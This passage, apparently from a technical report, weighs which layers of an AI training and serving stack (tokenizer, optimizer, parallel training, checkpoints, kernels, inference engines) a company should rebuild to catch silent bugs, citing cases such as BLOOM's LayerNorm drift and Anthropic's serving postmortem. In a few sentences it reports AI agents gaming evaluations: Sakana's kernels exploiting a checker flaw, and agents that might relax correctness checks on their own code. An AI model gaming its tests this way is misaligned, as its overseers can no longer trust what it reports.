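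Spot-checking is enough for the tokenizer because a program can run the usual checks, matching token IDs and exact decoding, on millions of strings. Rebuilding it is worthwhile mainly if the company wants to know whether its staff could train a model from scratch.

### The model code

Trained weights expose faults in the forward pass. If someone loads weights from a finished model into code that computes the forward pass incorrectly, the predictions immediately get much worse, as the first two rows of the Amazon table show. Fan and colleagues used this check when they moved public models into their own training software. They ran the same text through their version and the released one, and the losses agreed to within 1 percent.

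The method doesn't work on a new model with random weights. Such a model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss starts near ln 50,000, or about 10.8, whether or not the code is correct. A company that designs a new kind of model therefore has nothing to compare it with until someone writes a second version.

Some faults in model code don't affect training, only what comes after it. Dropout is a technique that sets randomly chosen numbers inside the model to zero during training, so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. It should be off during evaluation, but in Hugging Face's Transformers library, several models with a fast version of attention left it on, and their evaluation results changed from run to run. This could not have shown up in the training loss. The fault is small, but it matters to a company that uses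 evaluation scores to decide how to release a model.

On balance, a spot-check of the model code is enough when trained weights and a trustworthy second implementation exist. If either is missing, people should rebuild the forward pass. In both cases, the examiner should run the same input twice in evaluation mode to find leftover randomness.

### The optimizer

The optimizer is worth rebuilding because it updates every weight at every step, its code is short, and a recent case shows how long an error in it can last.

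*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault that entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer's data in the computer's main memory to save GPU memory. During gradient accumulation, the optimizer should receive the gradients from every piece of the batch, but the instruction that copied gradients to main memory ran only for the first piece. The GPU added up the remaining gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them.

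Suppose a batch has four pieces, whose gradients for one weight are 1, −2, 3 and 6. The correct total is 8, but the faulty program uses only the first piece's gradient, 1. If the −2 piece had come first, the program would have moved the weight the wrong way. Over many steps, the first pieces' gradients still point roughly downhill, so the loss falls even though the model learns from only a fraction of each batch.

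The fault affected several popular training tools built on DeepSpeed. Limozin and colleagues measured its effect by training a mathematics model on worked solutions and averaging its scores on six benchmarks. The model scored 48.3 when trained with both the DeepSpeed fault and a smaller fault in how the training tool averaged the loss, which is related to the gradient accumulation bug. Fixing only the DeepSpeed optimizer fault raised the score to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0.

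A series of papers reported that new ways of combining training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning beat the standard method of doing one after the other. In several of those papers, the faulty software had weakened the standard method's results. After the repairs, the standard method scored 57.0 on a set of mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best of the new methods. Readers had drawn the wrong conclusion about which method worked better, and they could not have detected the error from the papers' loss curves.

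An independent implementation was important in establishing the error. The same training in verl, a framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed, scored 53.8, close to the repaired program's score. The overall size of the gradients was also clearly smaller in the faulty version. A rebuilt optimizer would let a company make the same kind of comparison for its own code.

A common safeguard is to compare each new version of the training code with the previous one. Argonne maintains a modified copy of the training library torchtitan and merged outside changes into it 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, its engineers run 50 training steps and require the loss, the size of the gradients and the peak memory use to match the previous version exactly. Such a test could have revealed the DeepSpeed fault on the day it was introduced, if the test kept the optimizer's data in main memory and split each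 batch into several pieces. It can't reveal a fault that was already present when the comparisons began.

Optimizer settings can also be wrong. The slides for Jiang and colleagues' paper list the example of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, whose training applied weight decay to every parameter by mistake. Weight decay shrinks a weight slightly at each step, and engineers usually exempt certain small groups of weights. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 0.99999, so after 100,000 steps only 37 percent of the weight would remain if its gradients did not counteract the decay.

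The specification for a rebuilt optimizer should list which weights decay and which don't. The examiner should supply several pieces per batch with clearly different gradients, and turn on whatever memory-saving options the company uses.

### Parallel training

The best-known silent failure in parallel training occurred while training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, its developers trained it on 384 GPUs between March and July 2022, using software that combined Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed.

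BLOOM's training software split each large table of weights across a group of GPUs. Some layers are too small for splitting to be worth the extra communication. One is LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing between larger layers. Each GPU in the group keeps a complete copy of LayerNorm's weights, and the copies must stay identical.

Before each update, the optimizer applied gradient clipping, which scales down the gradient when it is too large. For layers that the software had not split, a bug in DeepSpeed's new optimizer caused clipping to happen only on the first GPU. A simplified example with one weight and two GPUs shows the effect. Both copies start at 1.0, the gradient is 4, the clipping limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. With the plain update rule the copies become

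GPU 1: 1.0 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

GPU 2: 1.0 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96.

At the next step, each GPU calculates with its own copy of LayerNorm, so the results also differ slightly, and nothing makes the copies match again. The gap between them can widen whenever clipping takes effect. The split weights on each GPU can adapt to the local copy, and the model as a whole keeps improving as long as it stays spread over the same GPUs.

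The damage appears when someone combines the parts into one file, to run the model elsewhere or to continue training on a different number of GPUs. The file holds only one copy of LayerNorm, and many of the other weights have adapted to a different copy. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and found that merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7 percent after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7 percent after 4,000.

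BLOOM's developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while they were investigating something else. Otherwise, it could have gone unnoticed until the end of three and a half months of training. The paper gives 9 days for the repair in one place and 12 in another, and the slides give 4.

Jiang and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck to find such errors automatically. It records what happens inside a training program that people believe is correct, and looks for rules that always hold under particular conditions. One rule was that copies of a weight must match across GPUs if the software has not split that weight. TrainCheck then tests the rules at every step of a new run. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck detected the error at the third, using a rule it had derived from a run on just two GPUs.

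TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 silent errors from real projects within one step of the fault taking effect. Programs that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size detected two. The researchers chose the 20 cases themselves, so the tool might do less well on others. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, a 2026 talk by Jiang and Huang, still describes commonly used monitoring as coarse and noisy.

A company should run checks like these whether or not it holds a rebuild test, because they add little overhead and cover every step of the real training run. But TrainCheck learns its rules from existing programs, so it may learn an error as a rule if an example program contains one. Engineers also have to understand the alarm, and the tool's reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and only came close in the other 8.

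A second tool, *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), compares parallel training with a simpler, trusted version that runs on a single device. It compares the values inside the model at each layer as well as the loss. To set the tolerance, it runs the single-device version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, and measures how much the results differ. Errors from bugs were roughly a hundred times larger than this difference.

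TTrace found 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, three of them previously unknown. Eight were wrong calculations, four were faulty communication between GPUs, and two were missing communication. In one of the last two, each GPU calculated part of the gradient for LayerNorm, but the program never added the parts together. If the parts are 3 and 1, both copies of the LayerNorm weights should move in proportion to 4, but one moves in proportion to 3 and the other in proportion to 1. The copies drift apart, as BLOOM's did for a different reason.

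With another of the bugs, the loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the correct one by 3 percent. TTrace detected the bug in one step and 54 seconds.

Its method depends on a trusted single-device program, and this is the best argument for including parallel training in a rebuild test. Participants would first write the simplest possible version for one device, which the company could keep as a reference. They would then split it over two or four GPUs, with gradient clipping turned on and at least one layer held in full on every GPU. They would not need to rebuild all of DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM, which would take far too long.

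A small version of the training code can't reproduce every fault. Fan and colleagues found that dividing one model into 32 successive stages halved the loss term that balances work among its parts, but changed the first loss by 0.00 percent. This fault would not appear on two GPUs. To catch it, the company would have to compare its production software with the small reference version at production settings, on a model small enough for both to run.

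### Checkpoints

An incomplete checkpoint doesn't normally affect the run that saved it, since the correct weights stay in memory and the loss continues to fall. In one of the 20 cases that Jiang and colleagues reproduced, a function in the Transformers library left some weights out of the file. TrainCheck didn't detect the error because it happened entirely inside the saving function and didn't affect the training steps.

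Checking only the weights after a restart misses errors in the optimizer's data. If that data is wrong, the model still answers questions normally, but training continues from the wrong state. One of BLOOM's full checkpoints took up 2.3 terabytes. The 16-bit weights made up 329 gigabytes of that, or about 14 percent, and much of the rest was the optimizer's data.

Checkpoint recovery needs only a spot-check unless the company wants to know whether people could write that software. The examiner stops a run, restores it from the checkpoint and compares every stored value with what was in memory, then has the run repeat a few steps it has already done. In production, ByteDance engineers sometimes go back several steps after restarting a job with new code and check that the loss matches the earlier curve bit for bit.

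Reinforcement learning adds another transfer of weights, from the training program to the inference engine. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a fault in a common setup where the two share GPUs. The engine, vLLM, sleeps during training. When it woke, it did not receive the new weights and kept generating attempts with the old ones. There was no warning, and the only symptom was a reward that never moved, which engineers could easily mistake for a sign that the task was too hard. Comparing a fingerprint of the weights on both sides after every update would catch the fault immediately.

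## Do GPU kernels and inference engines need to be rebuilt by hand?

Most companies can leave production kernels and the full inference engine out of a rebuild test. A few people should still write a simple attention kernel and a small engine, because a slow but correct version is enough to check what the production software computes. Speed matters if the company wants to know whether its staff could restore service or train a new model, and getting close to production speed takes far more work.

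### What a kernel adds to plain model code

In attention, the model gives each earlier token a score, s, and each token also has a list of numbers called its value, v. The result is an average of the values in which tokens with higher scores count more:

(e^s₁ · v₁ + e^s₂ · v₂ + …) / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

Plain model code can do this in a few lines, but e^s quickly becomes too large to store. At a score of 100, it exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. Programs therefore first subtract the largest score from every score, which leaves the average unchanged.

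A kernel that works through the scores in blocks can't do this directly, because it can't find the largest score until it has processed every block. Instead it keeps a running maximum, a running sum of the exponentials and a running total of the weighted values. Whenever a block raises the maximum, the kernel multiplies the old sum and total by e^(old maximum − new maximum). Suppose there are two blocks with one token each, with scores 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20.

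| | Maximum | Sum | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| After the second block | 3 | e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135 | 10e⁻² + 20 ≈ 21.353 |

Dividing the total by the sum gives about 18.81, the same as the plain formula. If the programmer forgot to rescale, the sum would be 2, the total 30 and the answer 15. But if the token with score 3 came first, the maximum would never rise and the faulty kernel would give the right answer. An examiner should therefore include test inputs whose largest score comes in a late block.

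The rest of the work is fitting the calculation to the chip. The blocks have to fit into a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. Three blocks of 64 tokens, with 128 sixteen-bit numbers per token, take up 48 kilobytes, and three blocks of 128 tokens take up 96 kilobytes. The engineer also decides which calculations to run while other data is still arriving. The best choices depend on the hardware. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), each recent generation of Nvidia GPUs has needed a new attention kernel to reach its potential, and the best kernels still take expert teams months. The arithmetic in the table doesn't change between generations, so it makes more sense to test that.

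### What an inference engine adds

An engine keeps two results from each earlier token, its value and its key. The key is the list of numbers that attention uses to calculate the token's score. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply, the model processes a total of 1,999 tokens with these stored results and would process 1,499,500 without them.

For a model with 32 layers that keeps 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers per token in each layer, the store takes 128 kilobytes per token, or a gigabyte for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. The engine therefore divides the memory into pages, shares pages between requests that begin with the same text, and deletes pages when space runs out. A mistake here could attach one request's stored text to another request, and the model might answer fluently from the wrong context.

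Batching makes the engine affordable to run. Suppose reading the model's weights from memory takes 10 milliseconds, which is nearly all of each step. One request alone gets 100 tokens per second, while 50 requests that share each read get close to 5,000 in total. A scheduler selects the requests for each step, adding new ones as others finish and splitting long prompts into chunks so that short requests don't have to wait.

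The last job is sampling, which means choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Many engines first discard the least likely tokens, then choose at random among the rest. This code is short but can change every answer.

### How much of this AI already writes

AI agents can write both kernels and engines, though developers have checked the results very differently. PyTorch's *KernelFalcon*, from November 2025, describes a system that solved all 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems made up of 100 single operations, 100 combinations of operations and 50 complete models. The system divides a model into pieces and normally starts four AI workers on each. Every worker writes a kernel and a test, runs the test, and uses any error message to try again. The system accepts the first kernel that passes for each piece, then puts the pieces back together and compares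 the whole with the PyTorch original.

PyTorch's account includes no speeds, and a language model wrote the tests as well as the kernels. The compiler stops a kernel from calling PyTorch's own operations, but the developers don't analyse the tests for cheating. Sakana's kernels had already exploited a flaw in the code used to evaluate them. If people have time to write only one thing at this level, the program that checks whether a kernel is correct is a better choice than the kernel.

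A contest at the MLSys 2026 conference judged AI-generated kernels on speed as well as correctness. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report that their University of Washington team took a first, a second and a third place among 245 submissions. No one on the team wrote or edited any kernel code. The agents wrote a working version in Triton, translated it to CUDA, then measured and improved it. For the second-place entry, people gave the agents directions, often a single sentence such as a suggestion to use a particular part of the chip. For the other two, the agents also chose the strategy.

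The team's first and second places were in separate categories, so they don't show that expert direction has stopped being useful. *Ask, Don't Equip* cites another account of the same contest, in which agents with expert directions beat the same agents working alone on every kernel. A company could test this skill cheaply by giving staff a slow kernel with its timing measurements and asking where the time goes.

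Nvidia's VibeTensor, from January 2026, covers much more of the stack. It does many of the same jobs as PyTorch, including calculating gradients and managing GPU memory, and agents wrote it in about two months. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *VibeTensor* that people set the goals but didn't review individual changes or run the tests themselves. The core has 63,543 lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about eight working weeks just to read it.

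VibeTensor trained three small models, but took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as PyTorch. An attention kernel from the same project ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's in the forward pass on a large training batch, but only 0.67 times as fast on small batches of prompts. VibeTensor was slow partly because a lock let only one backward pass run at a time. The lock was a reasonable safety measure on its own, but it left fast kernels idle.

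The agents' mistakes are useful to an examiner. While working on an attention kernel, they mixed up natural and base-2 logarithms. In the two-token example, using 2⁻² instead of e⁻² would give 18 rather than 18.81, an error that a very loose tolerance could miss. In another case, the program added up gradients in reused GPU memory without clearing it, and the loss went wrong only after many steps. A rebuilt kernel should therefore run inside a training loop for a while, even if it has passed a single comparison. Xu and colleagues advise against using VibeTensor in production.

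VibeServe, also from the University of Washington, generates a complete inference engine for one model, one kind of hardware and one kind of use. *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans the work, a second writes the code, a third checks accuracy and a fourth measures speed. The checker is separate because an agent that checked its own code might quietly relax its standard of correctness to keep a difficult speed-up.

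After about 30 rounds of changes, VibeServe's engine matched the throughput of vLLM, which people have optimised for years, on a standard setup (an 8-billion-weight Llama model on Nvidia's H100 chip). For less common uses, the team reports speed-ups of 1.69 to 6.27 times, but these are measured against different baselines.

| Task | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code when most of the output is predictable | vLLM without prediction | 5.95 |
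| Many questions about one long text | vLLM | 3.45 |
| Live speech recognition | vLLM with a plug-in | 1.69 |
| Structured output on a laptop | Ordinary token-by-token generation | 2.6 |
| Image generation on a laptop | The model's original PyTorch code | 6.27 |

The same image model gained much less on an H100, where its typical time fell from 873 to 687 milliseconds, a speed-up of about 1.27 times. Part of the laptop gain came from skipping one calculation on 15 of every 16 steps and reusing an old result, so the faster engine wasn't doing exactly the same arithmetic.

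These results make hand-written engines look less necessary for everyday work. A company could also end up with many specialised engines that no person has written or read. Production work still seems harder than these demonstrations, since OpenAI's agents finished only 25 percent of inference and serving tasks unaided.

### Three faults in Anthropic's serving software

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping silent failures that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

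The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, which were set up for a much longer context. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

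The second came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic did not say what share of requests it affected.

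A compiler bug caused the third fault, which was in sampling. Claude calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Suppose the model gives "anticlockwise" a probability of 0.90, "clockwise" 0.07 and "firmly" 0.03. If "anticlockwise" disappears, the engine will choose "clockwise" 70 percent of the time.

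Engineers had noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and, believing they had fixed the cause, removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second problem. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says the fault affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Opus 3 was probably affected too. Anthropic again did not say what share of requests was affected. It fixed the problem by switching to an exact method.

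The company's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints rose on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routing change made that day. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it, or whether engineers were using debugging tools. The programmer Mike Hearn noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, in a comment included in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

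A rebuilt engine would not have revealed the routing fault, because each server may have been working as its engineers had configured it. The remedy is to log which type of server answers each request. A slow reference engine could have helped with the other two faults. An engineer could feed both engines the same text and look for tokens whose probabilities differed widely. An even simpler test for the sampler, which needs no second engine, is to check that the most probable token always remains on the list.

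This comparison would have to use production batch sizes, since the bug appeared only at some batch sizes. The reference should also run on a different kind of chip, because the same compiler could put the same fault into both versions. Participants who rebuilt the sampler from a specification would probably have left out the December workaround, just as Anthropic's engineers did, unless someone had written down why it was there.

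### When training and serving disagree

In reinforcement learning, the inference engine that generates the model's attempts and the training program that calculates the gradients should compute the same probability for any given token. Yao, Liu and colleagues found large differences between the probabilities from vLLM, an inference engine, and those from FSDP, a PyTorch tool for training across many GPUs. For certain tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

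Rounding and the order of additions explain part of this, since the two programs use different kernels. The mismatch harms training because the update is calculated as if attempts followed the training program's probabilities. Suppose the engine gives "anticlockwise" a probability of 0.6 and the training program gives it 0.5. In 1,000 attempts, the word appears about 600 times instead of 500, so it has too much influence on the update. A standard correction multiplies each appearance's contribution by 0.5/0.6, which brings the effective number back to 500. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* recommends a version that caps this ratio.

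*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a small engine that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training program. To see how much harm the mismatch does by itself, the researchers trained a 30-billion-weight model twice, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. With vLLM, the model improved at first, but after step 280 its average reward on competition mathematics problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.534.

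In one experiment with a smaller model, the reward fell during the first 700 steps, but a common warning sign, a measure of how far the model's probabilities had moved, stayed almost flat. Engineers could easily have blamed the task or the reward code. VeXact was useful here even though it is about as short as nano-vLLM, a minimal inference engine. It is probably the best evidence that a small engine is worth building, although its developers also had to make it fast enough for real training.

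Different arithmetic is only one source of mismatch. The engine may also be using older weights, as when vLLM failed to receive an update after sleeping. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two causes with one extra calculation. They run the training program with the engine's older weights. If q is the engine's probability for a token, p_old is the training program's probability with those same weights and p_new is its probability with the latest weights, then

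ln(p_new/q) = ln(p_new/p_old) + ln(p_old/q).

The first term on the right comes from the change in weights and the second from the arithmetic. With p_new = 0.40, p_old = 0.32 and q = 0.30, the terms are about 0.22 and 0.06, so most of the gap comes from old weights.

A remedy for one cause of mismatch can fail on the other. Li and colleagues tested a correction that removes the average bias at each position. With an engine that used low-precision arithmetic, the trained model solved 46.5 percent of test problems, as many as with no mismatch. With an engine that kept its original weights for all 40 steps, it solved 12.2 percent. Participants who connect a rebuilt engine to a training program should measure the mismatch from each cause. They should also pass token IDs between the programs rather than text, because turning text back into tokens can produce a different sequence.

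An inference engine's workload can also affect evaluation results. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load from other requests on SGLang, another popular inference engine. Its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. The total score may change much less, because some wrong answers become right while some right ones become wrong. But if a company releases a model because it failed one particular dangerous task, a change in that answer could matter. A company that evaluates a model on one engine and serves it on another also has less reason to assume that users get the behaviour it measured.

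### Engines that repeat themselves exactly

An inference engine is deterministic if it always returns bit-for-bit identical probabilities for the same request, whatever else it is processing. The kernels that Thinking Machines published to achieve this slowed inference by 61.5 percent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's developers reduced the slowdown but still recommended their deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

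One user's request for deterministic results can slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one such request forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56 percent. It also points out that a company would have to maintain a second set of kernels for this purpose.

By September 2026, both vLLM and SGLang had deterministic modes, but these didn't work in every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them by changing the other requests in the batch, splitting prompts into different chunks, comparing tokens generated one by one with the same tokens processed together, and reusing stored text from earlier requests. On a Llama model, most configurations matched every time. On Google's Gemma 3, every configuration failed some comparisons in all four tests. In vLLM's deterministic mode, none of the 90 comparisons with differently split prompts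 matched.

Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. They also used proof-checking software to show that its scheduling, memory handling and kernels keep the results identical, assuming, among other things, that the compiler works correctly. Vosti was slower than the normal modes of both popular engines. A deterministic engine may still give the same wrong answer every time.

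Xin and colleagues have since removed most of the slowdown. They noticed that many fast kernels give consistent results on their own, and that results vary because the engine switches kernels or settings as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine which kernel and settings are used, and fixes them in advance. For one attention kernel, three values were enough. With Detent tuned for each workload, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.59 to 6.34 times for SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's in the same tests.

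The four comparisons in *Vosti* are worth copying in a rebuild test, whatever engine the company uses. Participants' engines don't need to match production exactly, but the examiner can check whether each engine gives consistent results when it processes the same request alone, in a batch, in chunks and with stored text. A large difference usually points to a fault in batching or memory. Small differences are normal unless the specification requires a deterministic engine.

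### A correct version or a fast one

An examiner can accept any engine that gives the right probabilities, or require it to reach a stated fraction of production speed as well.

An engine used to check safety claims must be correct, but it doesn't need to be fast. The examiner runs stored production replies through the slow engine and checks whether its probabilities match production's. Because each reply is already written, the engine can process it in one pass instead of generating it token by token. Even an engine ten times slower than production could check a useful sample overnight. Slow code is also easier to read, which helps when the results differ and someone has to find out which version is wrong.

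A replacement engine must be fast enough to restore essential service. If it is five times slower on the same hardware, it can handle only about a fifth of normal traffic. The company should work out how much of its traffic is essential in an emergency and set the minimum speed to match. If a tenth is enough, an engine up to ten times slower could pass. The test also needs a limit on waiting time, because large batches can keep total token throughput high while each user waits too long.

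Staff might recover faster by running the company's model on a public engine such as vLLM than by writing a new engine. The test could have them try this, again without AI. This is probably closer to what they would do in a real outage, and it would show whether they understand their own model well enough to move it. It won't work for every design; VibeServe's image model, for example, didn't fit any existing engine.

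Speed matters most for training a model from scratch. At VibeTensor's 1.7 to 6.2 times PyTorch's time, a three-month run would take between about 5 and 19 months. The examiner should measure the whole training step, however, since one slow kernel may matter less than it seems. If attention normally takes 20 percent of the time and a rebuilt kernel is five times slower, the step takes

0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8

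times as long. If the trusted base already includes a fast attention kernel, participants can use that one and write the slow version only for comparison.

A speed requirement should name the chip and several input sizes, and the worst result should decide whether the rebuild passes. VibeTensor's attention kernel, for example, would meet almost any requirement on large training batches but fail a strict one on small batches of prompts. The examiner should repeat the accuracy checks after the final optimization, because people under time pressure may take the same kinds of shortcuts as AI agents.

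The limit should also be generous. Students on Stanford's course write a tiled attention kernel as part of a roughly two-week assignment, while expert teams need months to get the most out of a new chip. A test that demanded 90 percent of production speed would mainly show whether the company still employs a kernel specialist, which it could find out without a test.

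## Which layers are stable enough to skip?

Most companies can probably skip the byte-pair tokenizer and the standard Transformer block. Optimizers seemed just as safe to skip until 2025, when developers of several large models began to replace the one that nearly everyone used. Companies should therefore set an expiry date for any decision to skip a layer, and still test a few skipped layers occasionally.

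### The compiler argument

Few programmers could write the compiler they use every day, but their programs still work. Chan and colleagues compare AI tools to programming languages, which let people write more complex software than they could in assembly (a notation close to the chip's own instructions) and still have it behave roughly as they intended. AI tools might do the same for researchers. If so, asking engineers to rebuild a tokenizer could be as pointless as asking a web developer to write a compiler. Testing a layer that staff would certainly pass also takes scarce time away from reward code and the optimizer.

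The comparison with compilers has limits. Programmers can rely on a compiler because the language has a written definition, several teams have written compilers for the popular languages, a huge number of programs exercise them, and specialists still maintain them. An agent that writes an optimizer from a request in English has no such definition to follow, and it may write different code for the same request.

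Even compilers can't be trusted unconditionally. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems, as one did in Anthropic's sampling code. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a joint position of regulators and technical advisers from nine countries, recommends compilers already widely used in comparable applications. After changing compiler versions, developers must retest the affected software unless they can show that the machine code is unchanged.

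### Four conditions for a skip

The reasons for trusting compilers suggest four conditions for skipping a layer in a rebuild test.

A layer needs a settled specification before the test can skip it. Two people who read the specification should build versions with the same outputs, and the company should have no plans to change it.

A skipped layer should have several versions that people wrote independently. If they agree, a serious mistake in all of them is unlikely. Copies don't count, and neither do versions whose authors followed the same faulty example. AI-written versions are weaker evidence because models that learned from the same public code may repeat the same mistakes.

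The company also needs a check that is practical to run after every change and that covers all the ways the output could be wrong. No check covers every one, but some come close.

Finally, some people must still work on the layer, because a check can detect a fault without helping anyone repair it. They don't have to be employees, but the company must be able to reach them during an outage.

Reward code would fail at least two of these conditions, because companies write their own and nobody has a complete check on whether the scoring is sensible. The table applies the first three conditions to layers that look more routine, and leaves out the fourth because it depends on the company.

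| Layer | Settled specification? | Independent versions? | Cheap and complete check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair tokenizer | Yes, once it covers ties and the initial splitting of text | Yes | Nearly: identical token IDs on millions of strings |
| Basic Transformer block | Yes for published designs | Yes for published designs | Good with trained weights, poor for a new design |
| Optimizer | AdamW yes, newer ones no | Many of AdamW, fewer of the others | Good for the formula, poor for memory-saving options |
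| Data loader | Usually specific to the company | Rarely | Partial: repeats and missing items |
| Checkpoint format | Yes for simple files, less so for a model split over many GPUs | Some | Good: restore and compare every value |

The tokenizer comes closest to being clearly safe to skip. The Transformer block is also reasonable to skip if the company uses a published design, because its code can be checked against another implementation. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model for advertising work, which its developers built from DeepSeek-R1 with training software based on Megatron. Before training, they matched the settings of each operation to Hugging Face's version of DeepSeek and compared the two on public benchmarks. The scores differed by 0.64 percentage points on a programming test and by 0.24 on a test of general knowledge. Comparing token probabilities would have been a stricter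 check, but neither check is possible for a new design with no second implementation.

Data loaders fail two conditions for skipping because each company mixes, orders and restarts its data differently, even though much of the code only moves text around. Spot-checks will find more faults than a rebuild would, but the company shouldn't assume that its staff could write the loader again.

The checkpoint file format is much easier to skip than the code that uses it. Staff can look up how a format arranges values in a file, but the code that gathers those values from hundreds of GPUs and redistributes them across more or fewer GPUs changes with the parallel training setup.

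### How the optimizer stopped being settled

In 2024, AdamW would have met the first three conditions easily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the unchallenged default for nearly a decade. *Gluon* (May 2025) said only that a shift "may now be underway". The main challenger was Muon, which several very large models have since used.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with the Muon optimizer. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its loss. An earlier model, Moonlight, had shown that Muon could work at a fairly large scale. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonlight has 16 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time, and its developers trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens. They first had to add weight decay to Muon and adjust the size of its updates.

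Smaller teams have switched too. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese model whose developers compared AdamW with a mixture of AdamW and Muon on about 25 billion tokens. They chose the mixture for the full run because the size of the gradient varied much less from step to step (a volatility of 0.077 against 0.191).

Muon isn't a small modification of AdamW. AdamW adjusts each weight according to that weight's own gradients. Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a whole table of weights and orthogonalizes it, which gives the update equal strength in every direction. Suppose that the first gradient for a table of four weights is

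(2, 1)
(1, 2).

This table stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 1. Muon sets both factors to 1. Before scaling by the learning rate, and leaving out weight decay, the two optimizers' first updates are

AdamW: (1, 1), (1, 1)

Muon: (1, 0), (0, 1).

AdamW moves all four weights equally, while Muon moves only two of them. Muon approximates its update with a series of matrix multiplications called Newton–Schulz iteration. Writing AdamW from memory therefore doesn't show that an engineer could write Muon.

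The change also affects other layers. GPUs that split a table between them can each apply AdamW to their own part once they have the right gradients, but Muon needs the whole table. If two GPUs hold one row each and orthogonalize it separately, they get the wrong result, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). This would probably fail silently. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) mentions a variant, MuonBP, designed to reduce the extra communication between GPUs. Checkpoints also change, because Muon stores one running average per weight and AdamW stores two.

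AdamW is still in use. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looked at the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index. Every disclosed optimizer was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and even the developers who used Muon trained some weights with AdamW. Companies that don't disclose their optimizer may have switched from AdamW earlier or not at all.

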